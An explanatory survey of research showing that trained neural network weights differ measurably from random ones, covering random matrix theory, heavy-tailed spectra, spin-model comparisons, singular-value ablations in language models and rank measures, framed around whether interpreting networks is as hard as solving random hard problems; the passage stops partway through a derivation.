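# Evidence that trained neural network weights are far from random

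## What random weights are, and which argument the evidence bears on

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of learned numbers called weights. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by starting with random values and adjusting them in many small steps until the network does its task well. The trained weights, which number in the billions in a large language model, still look like noise to anyone who opens the file. However, researchers can measure many differences between trained weights and noise. For example, engineers can delete or coarsely round a good share of the trained weights and lose little performance.

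These differences matter for the practical question of whether people can find out what a network will do by examining its weights. One argument for pessimism compares a trained network to a random instance of a hard computational problem, which no known method can solve even though nobody designed it to be hard. The comparison holds only if trained weights are random in some relevant sense, and "random" has several senses.

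### Weight matrices and singular values

A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table called a weight matrix, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron. A layer with two inputs and two neurons might have the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

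$W$ maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is about 6.7 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is about 2.2 times as long. It stretches no direction more than (1, 1) or less than (1, −1). These two stretching factors, √45 and √5, are the singular values of $W$, and a matrix's singular values together are called its spectrum. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of $W^TW$, and they add up to the sum of the squared entries of $W$, here 50.

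Singular values are convenient to compare because reordering a layer's neurons, which reorders the rows of $W$, doesn't change them. Schürholt (2024) points out in *Hyper-Representations* that swapping neurons, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ equivalent versions. Comparing two networks' weights position by position therefore tells us very little.

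The random starting values follow a recipe called the initialization. *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (Barney, Winer and Galitski, 2024) uses the usual version, in which the computer draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. A neuron adds up $n$ products, and this variance keeps the sum from growing or shrinking as a signal passes through many layers.

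Training then proceeds by gradient descent. The program runs the network on a batch of examples and condenses its errors into one number, the loss $L$. It works out how the loss would change if each weight $w$ moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Under this rule the finished matrix is the initial one plus the sum of all the steps, so a good deal of the original noise may still be in there.

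### Random compared with what

The claim that trained weights are "not random" has meaning only relative to a null model, the random object they are compared with. Different null models preserve different effects of training.

The simplest kind of random weights is a fresh draw from the initialization, which mathematicians understand well. The Marchenko-Pastur law, for instance, gives the range of singular values that a large matrix of independent random entries can have. In the normalization that *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) uses, the largest singular value of a square matrix is about 2. For whole networks, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when the nonlinear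 function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition but plain ReLU does not, so a wide ReLU network's outputs on different inputs can be related even when its weights are random.

A difference from the fresh draw shows that training changed the weights, but it doesn't show how. Training might have made all the weights larger, or made a few of them very large. Either change would be a departure from the null model, even if the arrangement of the weights didn't matter.

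Shuffling deals with this. The researcher takes the trained matrix and puts its entries in random order, which keeps the histogram exactly and destroys the arrangement. Any systematic difference between the trained matrix and its shuffles must then come from arrangement. One shuffle of the small matrix above is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose squared singular values are 40 and 10, where the original had 45 and 5. Another shuffle gives about 47 and 3. The original falls in the middle of its own shuffles, so its spectrum is no evidence of structure at all. With hundreds of rows and well-behaved entries, the shuffles agree closely with one another, and the test becomes sharp.

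Shuffling a matrix's entries cannot remove an unusually large one. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) works out when such an entry pushes a singular value outside the random range, wherever in the matrix it lands. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of otherwise ordinary noise, the standard threshold is a single entry about 32 times the typical size. Prakash and Martin (2026) built a diagnostic on the same effect in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They shuffled each layer's entries, fitted a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the shuffled spectrum, and counted the values far beyond its edge. In one test, they trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. The count stayed near zero while the network learned to handle new images. It rose only much later, when accuracy on new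 images fell again while accuracy on the training images stayed near perfect. Training produced those outliers, but a researcher who compared only trained with shuffled spectra would have counted them as part of the random baseline.

The remaining null model keeps much more. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) measured the covariance of each layer's incoming weights, meaning how much the weights on each pair of inputs vary together across the layer's neurons. They then drew new neurons from a normal distribution with that covariance, rotating each layer to fit the new neurons in the layer before it. In the small example, a new neuron's two weights would tend to have the same sign and similar sizes, but neither (3, 0) nor (4, 5) would reappear.

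Guth and colleagues tried this on image classifiers that combine fixed filters with learned weights. When the layers were wide enough, the redrawn networks recovered most of the trained networks' accuracy. So the covariance captured most of what these wide networks had learned, and their individual neurons were close to interchangeable random samples. But Guth and colleagues think the normal distribution is too restrictive to describe all trained networks.

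Comparing trained weights with random weights drawn with the same covariance can reveal structure that correlations miss, such as a single neuron with a specific function. The comparison reveals almost nothing about the spectrum, because the covariance already fixes the singular values up to sampling noise. A close match doesn't show that the weights are untrained, because the null model contains the learned correlations. A network can therefore be quite near a covariance draw and still very far from a fresh draw.

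### Eleven transformers as magnets

A comparison from physics shows how much the choice of null model matters. Stosic, Stosic and Stosic (2022), in *Ising models of deep neural networks*, took eleven pretrained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and treated each as an Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. Every neuron becomes a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1). Every weight $J_{ij}$ becomes a coupling between two spins in neighbouring layers, and the whole has the energy

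$$E=-\sum J_{ij}S_iS_j.$$

A positive weight lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. If the weights have no pattern, their contributions to the energy mostly cancel, so no arrangement of spins gets very far from zero energy. The range of possible energies is wider when the weights are consistent enough for some arrangements to satisfy many large ones at once.

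Stosic and colleagues estimated that range with a random walk that flips spins and is biased toward energies it has visited less. For their null model, they shuffled the trained weights instead of using a fresh initialization, because training can change the histogram of the weights and a fresh initialization would differ for that reason alone. The language model bert-base had a range of 2.74 energy units per spin after training and 0.90 after shuffling. For the image model vit-base, the figures were 8.84 and 1.89. Shuffling a fifth of bert-base's weights reduced its range to the fully shuffled level.

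Some networks showed no clear gap. The image model deit-base scored 0.44 trained and 0.43 shuffled, and the language model bloom-350m scored 0.22 and 0.19. The gap also nearly vanished when Stosic and colleagues included only a few layers. They conclude that the structure spans the network and that no single weight matrix would reveal it, which is in tension with the large literature on the spectra of single matrices.

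These numbers call for caution, partly because the shuffle moved weights between layers as well as within them, so it erased differences of scale between layers along with the arrangement inside each one. The ranges are also incomplete. Couplings join only neighbouring layers, so flipping every spin in alternate layers turns any energy $E$ into $-E$, and the true range must be symmetric around zero. The published range for bert-base runs from −2.01 to 0.73, so the random walk evidently missed some of the extremes, and the widths are lower limits. The same search did reach much more extreme energies in most of the trained networks than in the shuffled ones. This could be because the shuffled networks have no such energies, or because structure makes them easier to find.

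### The analogy with random hard problems

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, which an adversary may choose. It is hard in the average case if no efficient algorithm solves most instances drawn at random from a stated distribution.

The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Computer scientists believe that some problems are hard on randomly drawn instances, with no adversary involved.
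2. Trained weights resemble such random draws.
3. So finding out what a trained network will do may be hard, although nobody hid anything in it.

Premise 1 is an unproven belief about particular problems, and it doesn't extend to every question about a random object. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, found a way to estimate the average output of a wide, freshly initialized network from its weights alone, without running it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for wide enough networks, this takes less compute than running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The method works because the weights are random, and ARC expects that it would need changes to work on trained networks. So the argument has to concern harder questions than estimating an average, such as whether even one input produces a harmful output.

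Premise 2 gets some support from a common intuition, described by Daniely and Vardi (2020) in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, that the weights of real networks are not arbitrary but have "random-like" properties. Theorists had hoped that such properties would make networks easy to learn. Daniely and Vardi showed, under a standard hardness assumption, that for several natural distributions of weights most networks are hard to learn, even with only two layers. However, their learner is given only examples of a network's inputs and outputs, while someone inspecting a finished model has the considerable advantage of seeing its weights.

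The conclusion in line 3 is close to a suspicion that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson voices in *Theory and AI Alignment*. If a network with random-looking weights happens never to give a bad output, he doubts that there must be a short, checkable reason, and thinks the default might be some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a related difficulty, that a formal proof about a network often has to establish that structure is absent, and nobody has a good way of proving that.

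Evidence about trained weights challenges premise 2. If trained weights differ measurably from the random draws for which anyone believes hardness holds, the argument gives no reason to expect hardness in trained networks. This challenge can still fall short in three ways.

The tests may miss learned structure, or detect structure that is irrelevant to the question. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney warn in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a matrix can fit the Marchenko-Pastur distribution well without being random. A well-trained matrix can be the sum of a large random part and a small learned part, and its spectrum then looks like noise even though the learned part affects the network's output. A spectrum may also show conclusively that a layer favours a few directions, yet not help someone understand how the network behaves on one rare input.

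Trained weights may keep enough randomness for some questions about them to stay hard. Barney and colleagues used the same translation into spins as the transformer study, but compared trained weights with the initialization. They proved that an untrained network corresponds to a spin glass, a magnet whose conflicting random couplings leave it with a huge number of separate low-energy states. They then trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. Early in training, a few eigenvalues of the coupling matrix split off from the rest, and the spin glass changed to a phase with a single dominant pattern. But the bulk of the eigenvalues kept the distribution it had before training, so if a question is hard because of the bulk, the few outliers will not make it easy. The analysis covers only temperatures near the transition, and Barney and colleagues say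 that more competing states may appear at lower ones. Later work, such as *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025), builds spin models from individual networks to track their training and capacity.

Structured instances may also be hard. A theorem of Daniely and Vardi shows that learning remains hard when neurons are drawn with any fixed covariance that leaves no direction with zero variance, at least when an adversary may choose the input distribution. Correlated weights therefore do not by themselves make a network easy to learn. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests treating an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other, more structured distribution. On that view, a departure from the initialization only changes which distribution the hardness question is about. The same essay discusses obfuscated programs, which most cryptographers believe can exist.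 No efficient reader of such a program's code learns more than its inputs and outputs would show. These programs are highly structured, but someone has to build them that way. Whether gradient descent ever produces anything similar by accident is a separate question from whether the weights it produces look random.

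## The spectrum of trained weight matrices

If someone draws a large matrix of independent random numbers twice, the two sets of entries will have nothing in common, but the two spectra will be almost identical. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives their shared shape. Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m\le n$, whose independent entries have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and write $\tilde\sigma=\sigma\sqrt n$. For large matrices, the singular values $\nu$ have the density

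$$P(\nu)=\frac{n/m}{\pi\tilde\sigma^2\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}$$

between the two edges

$$\nu_\pm=\tilde\sigma\left(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

and the density is zero outside them.

Suppose the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, the size of some matrices in current language models, and its entries are normally distributed with variance 1/4096. Then $\tilde\sigma=1$ and $m/n=1$, so the singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, and the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{4-\nu^2}/\pi$, a quarter circle. About 61% of the singular values lie below 1, and only about 55 of the 4,096 lie above 1.9. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* estimates that chance moves the largest squared singular value of such a matrix by only about 0.01 from its limit of 4. A singular value of 2.1 would therefore be strong evidence against pure noise.

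Many weight matrices are not square, which moves the lower edge of the bulk above zero. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a 9,216 by 4,096 matrix in its first dense layer (a layer that connects every input to every neuron). If that matrix had random entries with $\tilde\sigma=1$, all its singular values would lie between 1/3 and 5/3. Training can therefore produce outliers below the bulk as well as above it, and the ones below matter in language models.

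### Fitting a bulk and a tail

Martin and Mahoney use the law to classify trained matrices. They compute the squared singular values $\lambda$ of a layer and plot their histogram. They then lay a Marchenko-Pastur curve over it, keeping the matrix's proportions fixed and adjusting the variance until the curve fits the bulk by eye. Values beyond the curve's upper edge are outliers. If there is a long tail, they fit a power law to it,

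$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha},$$

choosing the exponent $\alpha$ that makes the observed values most probable. With $\alpha=2$, doubling $\lambda$ cuts the density to a quarter, and with $\alpha=3$ to an eighth, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

Fitting a curve to the bulk requires judgement. For one layer of a small network, Martin and Mahoney could justify counting either 9 or 18 outliers, depending on which part of the bulk the curve matched best. Their power-law estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

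Martin and Mahoney sort the spectra of trained weight matrices into five phases plus a degenerate one. In MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, they produced all five main phases in a single layer by changing only the batch size, the number of images used for each gradient step.

| Phase | Shape of the spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | A Marchenko-Pastur curve fits all of it | 250 and above |
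| Bleeding-out | Some values lie just past the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | A few outliers stand well clear of the bulk | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk slopes into a tail | Below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko-Pastur curve fits well | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many values are at or near zero | Needs an extreme penalty on large weights |

Accuracy on new images generally rose as batch size fell. Martin and Mahoney suggest that averaging over many images obscures fine correlations in the data that the network can learn from small batches, but they don't make a strong causal claim. The networks trained with large batches still classified images with some success, which supports their warning that weights can contain learned structure even when their spectrum looks random.

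The older and smaller networks built for real use fell in the middle of this sequence. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit reader from 1998, to 99.25% accuracy. A Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted the bulk of its first dense layer's spectrum very well up to $\lambda\approx3.5$, and a handful of outliers extended to about 25. The spectrum of AlexNet's first dense layer, by contrast, had no visible edge. Martin and Mahoney found no good Marchenko-Pastur fit for its second dense layer, even when they let the matrix's proportions vary.

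The exponents for AlexNet's three dense layers were 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Those for the dense layers of the VGG family of image classifiers ranged from 1.95 to 3.03, and those for the final layers of the ResNet family from 3.34 to 3.57. Inception v3 had higher exponents, 5.26 and 4.48, because its spectra had two humps. Across all the image and language-processing models that Martin and Mahoney fitted, more than 80% of the layers had exponents between 2 and 4. They call their interpretation heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything that reduces a network's tendency to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Their theory is that ordinary training does some of this on its own, by building correlations of every size into the weights.

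### Large singular values without large entries

A heavy tail could also come from a few very large entries, which create outliers even in a shuffled matrix. Martin and Mahoney use random matrices with such entries as a model, and the spectrum of AlexNet's last layer closely resembles that of a random matrix whose entry distribution falls off as $1/x^{3.5}$. They use this model only to describe the spectrum, and think the tail in the real matrix comes from correlations among entries of ordinary size.

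The 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix shows how correlations can do this. Its entries have a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. If we give every row and column a random sign, then add 0.0007 to each entry whose row and column signs agree and subtract 0.0007 from the rest, each entry changes by less than 5% of the typical size, so a histogram of the entries looks the same. But for an input that matches the column signs, all 4,096 changes in a row add up, and the largest singular value rises from 2 to about 3.2. A pattern less than a third as strong would stay hidden inside the bulk. Shuffling the entries breaks up the pattern and removes the outlier. A trained matrix with many sign patterns like this, of many different strengths, would have a tail instead of a single outlier.

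*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) treats as established that the weight matrices of large trained models have heavy-tailed spectra but no heavy tail in their entries. The published shuffling experiments give weaker support for this. Martin and Mahoney shuffled layers of MiniAlexNet and got a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum with a sharp edge, but before shuffling those layers had spikes and no full heavy tail. The argument for AlexNet and the other large models is indirect. If their entries are not heavy-tailed, their shuffled spectra must follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and their trained spectra look nothing like it.

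### How much of the spectrum still looks random

The overall shape of a spectrum depends on the kind of matrix, but some finer statistics are the same for nearly all random matrices. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) compared the weight matrices of trained networks with those statistics. The networks ranged from small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only dense layers, to pretrained AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

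One such statistic is the gap between neighbouring singular values. After rescaling the spectrum so that the average gap is 1, the gaps $s$ in a random matrix closely follow the Wigner surmise,

$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Small gaps are rare under this formula, as if the singular values repelled one another: fewer than 1% are below 0.1, compared with almost 10% for points scattered independently along a line. Thamm and colleagues compared each layer's gaps with the formula and computed a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large if the formula were right. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as a rejection. The table gives these p-values alongside those from a separate test of whether the tail follows a power law.

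| Network | Gap test, by layer | Power-law test |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with 512-neuron hidden layers, three runs | 0.347 to 0.993 | – |
| MLP with a 1,024-neuron first layer | 0.799, 0.812, 0.792 | 0.0019 (layer 2) |
| Small convolutional network, one layer | 0.859 | 0.963 |
| AlexNet, dense layers | 0.670, 0.229, 0.160 | 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.999 |
| VGG16, dense layers | 0.923, 0.312, 0.309 | – |
| VGG19, dense layers | 0.376, 0.652, 0.557 | 0.0011, 0.0007, 0.059 |

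No layer failed the gap test. Thamm and colleagues also measured the number variance, which detects longer-range order. They slid a window along the rescaled spectrum and recorded how much the number of singular values inside it varied. For a window that holds 10 values on average, random matrix theory gives a variance of about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent points. The variance in the trained networks stayed close to the random-matrix curve.

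Thamm and colleagues' third test examined the singular vectors, the directions that the matrix stretches by its singular values. In a random matrix with $m$ columns, the entries of each vector approximately follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. For most vectors in the trained matrices, they could not reject this distribution. The p-values were lower for the vectors with the largest singular values, so they infer that the learned information is mainly in those vectors and that most of the matrix contains no relevant information.

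That inference is stronger than the tests can support. Stretching a Gaussian matrix along some of its input directions can drastically change the overall shape of its spectrum, yet neighbouring singular values still repel one another in the same way. The gap test is therefore close to useless for detecting that kind of structure. Thamm and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a network perfectly learns to imitate another network with random weights. The trained weights will then pass every test for randomness, although all of them matter.

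They also trained one network "lazily", so that the weights barely moved from their starting values. Its spectrum stayed almost exactly Marchenko-Pastur and its singular vectors looked random, but it still classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. They found a low-rank learned part, confined to a few directions, only after subtracting the initial weights.

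They also dispute the power law. A true power law gives a flat stretch on a plot of the tail's local slope, and they found none for most layers. They rejected a power law in six of the eight layers they tested. VGG19's third layer narrowly passed the direct test, but they still rejected a power law there because a truncated power law, which falls off exponentially at the far end, fitted significantly better.

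The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Where they fitted the same AlexNet and VGG19 layers, they got the same exponents to within rounding. Martin and Mahoney compared several standard curves and found that a power law or a truncated power law always fitted best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether a power law fitted well in absolute terms, which even the best of several curves can fail to do. Both groups found tails that extend far beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge, and this is the finding that bears on whether trained weights are random. The exponent $\alpha$ is better treated as a rough summary of how heavy a tail is than as a property of the network.

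### Which matrices leave the bulk in language models

Those tests covered image classifiers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined three pretrained language models: BERT, the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and Llama-3.1-8B. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with several kinds of weight matrix. The query and key matrices determine how much each piece of text draws on each other piece. The value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the attention-output matrix feeds the result back into the model's running representation. An up-projection then expands that representation into a wider layer, and a down-projection compresses it again. Llama also has a gate matrix, which scales the expanded values.

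Averaged over all blocks, the query matrices of all three models had clear outliers above the Marchenko-Pastur edge, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the random curve. Staats and colleagues tracked Pythia's weights over time and found that the value matrix in block 20 developed strong outliers late in training, while the one in block 2, near the input, developed fewer and smaller ones.

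An outlier shows that a direction is unusual, but not that the model uses it. To check this, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and recorded the inputs to each layer, called activations. They computed the covariance matrix of these activations, whose eigenvectors $f_j$ are the main directions along which the inputs vary. For each right singular vector $v_k$ of the weight matrix, meaning each input direction that the layer stretches by a single factor, they took the best match:

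$$O_k=\max_j\,(v_k\cdot f_j).$$

A value of 1 means the two directions coincide. For a random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions, the best match would typically be about 0.12.

In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was considerably lower in the bulk. In block 10 of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices had high-overlap outliers among the largest singular values, while the attention-output matrices had neither outliers nor high overlap. Pythia's up- and down-projections had high-overlap outliers at both ends. Llama's up-projection and gate matrices also had them among the smallest singular values, but its down-projection did not. In block 15, however, Pythia's attention-output matrix did show some overlap for its largest singular values.

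This is better evidence of learned structure than the spectrum alone, because the covariance matrix comes from data that was not used to find the outliers. The timing is also consistent with learning, since there was no overlap at the start of Pythia's training. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular directions of every kind of matrix had begun to line up with the activations, though the attention-output matrix later lost its alignment. The smallest singular directions lined up only in the later stages of training.

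Outliers below the bulk are possible because up-projections are far from square. BERT's up-projections are 3,072 by 768, so with $\tilde\sigma=1$ their random singular values would lie between 1/2 and 3/2. Training can push a direction's singular value well below that range, which weakens that direction relative to the others. In a square matrix, many random singular values are already close to zero, so a few more would not stand out.

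### Removing parts of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues then removed parts of the spectrum to test how each part affected the model's predictions. They ranked the singular values of each matrix, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in every matrix of one kind throughout Pythia. They measured how much this raised perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text worse.

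Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every kind of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did steadily less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had a significant effect. But in the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing a group from the middle. Compressing a model by discarding the smallest singular values, which contribute least to the size of the matrix, could therefore remove something important. One plausible reason is that the directions associated with these values line up with directions in which the activations vary a lot, so even a small stretching factor leaves a noticeable signal.

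Earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values matter, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, explains part of the disagreement. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning did not detectably change the final accuracy across five runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning brought accuracy close to guessing. Staats and colleagues warn that compressing a language model after its developers have trained it to behave safely might undo that training. They did not test a safety-trained model, so this warning is an extrapolation from the question-answering task.

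The deletion experiments also show that a network can depend on the random-looking part of a weight matrix. Staats and colleagues removed the smallest 20% of singular values from a small image classifier with almost no loss of accuracy when it had been trained ordinarily, but the same removal significantly hurt a lazily trained network. They also trained a classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random initial values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when every layer learned. Removing 80% of the sum of the singular values from those two layers reduced the frozen network to guessing, while the fully trained one kept 50% accuracy. The later layers of the frozen network had therefore come to depend on the details of the first two, even though those were pure noise.

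### Where the tail comes from

Hodgkinson and colleagues compare possible causes of the heavy tail. Heavy-tailed entries would produce one, but trained entries are not heavy-tailed. Training near the edge of instability can produce rare, very large fluctuations, but in existing analyses these would also appear in the entries. A more popular idea is that the tail comes from the data, since the covariance matrices of large datasets often have power-law spectra. If the data were the only cause, different networks trained on the same data should have similar exponents. But Martin and Mahoney reported exponents of 3.54 for the final layer of ResNet50 and 2.09 for that of VGG16, both trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

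Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore look for an additional cause in the structure of the network, and their model starts from the repulsion between neighbouring values. They write the joint density of $N$ eigenvalues as

$$q(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N)\propto\prod_i e^{-V(\lambda_i)}\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/N}.$$

The function $V$ governs where each eigenvalue would lie by itself. The second product is zero whenever two eigenvalues coincide, so eigenvalues repel each other, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of this repulsion. For a symmetric matrix with no special structure, $\kappa$ equals $N$. The strong repulsion then packs the eigenvalues into a band with sharp edges, and as $N$ grows the model gives the Marchenko-Pastur law. If $\kappa$ stays finite as $N$ grows, the eigenvalues behave more like independent draws, and some lie far from the rest. This case is called the high-temperature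 Marchenko-Pastur ensemble because, in physics, heat weakens the effect of forces between particles.

Structure in the matrix reduces $\kappa$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 symmetric matrix made of 16 by 16 blocks, $\kappa$ is 1,024 with no further restrictions, about 15 if only the blocks on the diagonal are nonzero, and 0 if the matrix is diagonal. It is about 4 if the eigenvectors are built from those of two smaller matrices, a pattern that researchers have proposed for the matrices describing a network's features. Heavy tails can therefore arise without any unusually large entries. With suitable values of $\kappa$, the model also reproduces the phases in MiniAlexNet's spectra.

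For weight matrices, the model gives a power law with an exponential cutoff. This agrees with Thamm and colleagues' finding that a pure power law usually fails, although Mahoney, who proposed the heavy-tailed theory, is one of the model's creators. The weak point is that the result for weight matrices assumes reduced repulsion in the network's features instead of deriving it from gradient descent. The result also covers only a single linear layer fitted to those features. In the model, the reduced repulsion comes from structured eigenvectors, which fits somewhat poorly with the finding that most singular vectors in trained image classifiers passed the test for randomness. However, testing one vector at a time could miss structure that the vectors share.

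### Whether a heavier tail means a better network

Researchers have used the heaviness of the tail to estimate a network's quality without test data. This would be useful when a developer has published a model's weights but not its training data. In earlier work, measures based on the tail's exponent tracked the accuracy of image models within the same family. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues set out to explain this result in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). Existing derivations of this relationship, such as Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs's semi-empirical theory of learning (SETOL), rest on heuristic arguments from statistical physics.

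Wilson and colleagues start from Bayesian statistics. They treat the final layer's weights $W$ as unknowns and ask how probable the training targets are, given the features that the rest of the network has learned. A higher probability means better features. They assume squared-error loss, and a final layer that fits the training targets exactly with the smallest possible weights. Under these assumptions, everything that differs between two networks trained on the same data reduces to a "free energy" that depends only on $W$:

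$$\mathcal F=\frac{\lambda}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}(W^TW)-\frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^TW)+\frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs and $\lambda$ is now a constant that sets the expected scale of the weights. A lower free energy $\mathcal F$ is better. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimize $\mathcal F$ reduces it to a constant plus half the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values divided by their geometric mean. The 2 by 2 matrix from the previous section had squared singular values 45 and 5, with an arithmetic mean of 25 and a geometric mean of 15. One of its shuffles had 40 and 10, with an arithmetic mean of 25 and a geometric mean of 20, so the shuffle has the lower free energy. The free energy is lowest when all the singular values are equal.

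For pretrained image models, the free energy of the final layer had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. Neither of these language-model correlations is significant at the 5% level, which would require about −0.89 with six models. The models within each family also differ in size, which affects accuracy by itself, and the derivation doesn't strictly apply to language models because they don't fit their training data exactly. The correlation disappeared for vision transformers and for networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) before the final layer. The older heavy-tail measures did equally badly on those networks.

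Wilson and colleagues also measured the free energy during training, for ResNet50 on two sets of small images and for Pythia models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Its correlations with test error were above 0.92. But for these runs they set $\lambda$ from the weights at the moment when test error was lowest. If only the overall scale of the weights changes, that choice puts the minimum of the free energy at the same moment, whatever the shape of the spectrum. They acknowledge that they had to tune $\lambda$ after the fact for the image models, and they leave deriving it in advance to future work.

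To include the tail, they assume the spectrum follows the high-temperature ensemble, with an added parameter $\beta$ that sets where the exponential cutoff begins. They call the ratio $\kappa/\beta$ heaviness. They prove that for a fixed $\kappa$ there is a single best heaviness, and that once a network has reached it, a larger $\kappa$ lowers the free energy further. In their experiments, training mostly changed $\kappa/\beta$ in the image models, while in the Pythia models $\kappa/\beta$ reached its best value early and $\kappa$ then increased.

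They take this as support for the heavy-tailed theory, but the meaning of "heavy" has changed. When Wilson and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed, a larger $\kappa$ stretches the tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues instead rescale every spectrum to the same mean, and then a larger $\kappa$ makes the tail lighter and the spectrum more like Marchenko-Pastur. At the best ratio, when the smallest singular values are close to zero, the mean is fixed. The theorem therefore implies that a more even spectrum is better once the scale is right, as the ratio of means also suggests. That is hard to reconcile with the original claim that heavier tails go with better networks. The original measures average over many layers, while the derivation covers only the last one, so they could both be right about different parts of a network, but nobody has yet shown this.

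## How many directions a weight matrix uses

A spectrum can contain thousands of singular values, and researchers often condense it into a single number: how many directions the matrix uses. The strict version of this is the rank, the number of singular values that are not zero. A matrix of rank 8 turns every input into a combination of the same 8 output directions. But a trace of noise makes every singular value nonzero, so nearly all trained matrices have full rank. Researchers therefore use softer measures. For singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the two most common are

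$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\quad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Stable rank and effective rank both equal the exact rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and both approach 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest. Between these extremes, they can differ. The 2 by 2 matrix from the first section has singular values √45 and √5, so its rank is 2, its stable rank is 50/45, or about 1.1, and its effective rank is about 1.75. Stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, while effective rank gives more weight to the small ones. Some papers compute effective rank from the squared singular values, which gives lower numbers, so values from different papers are often not comparable.

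### What noise scores

A square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$ has $n^2$ entries, so its squared entries, and therefore its squared singular values, add up to about $n$. The largest singular value is about 2, so the stable rank is about $n/4$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise therefore has a stable rank of only about 1,024. For an $m$ by $n$ matrix, Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, gives the general formula

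$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2},$$

which comes to about 341 for BERT's 3,072 by 768 up-projections.

Noise also looks concentrated by other measures. Writing a singular value of the square matrix as $\nu=2\cos\theta$ and integrating the quarter-circle density gives

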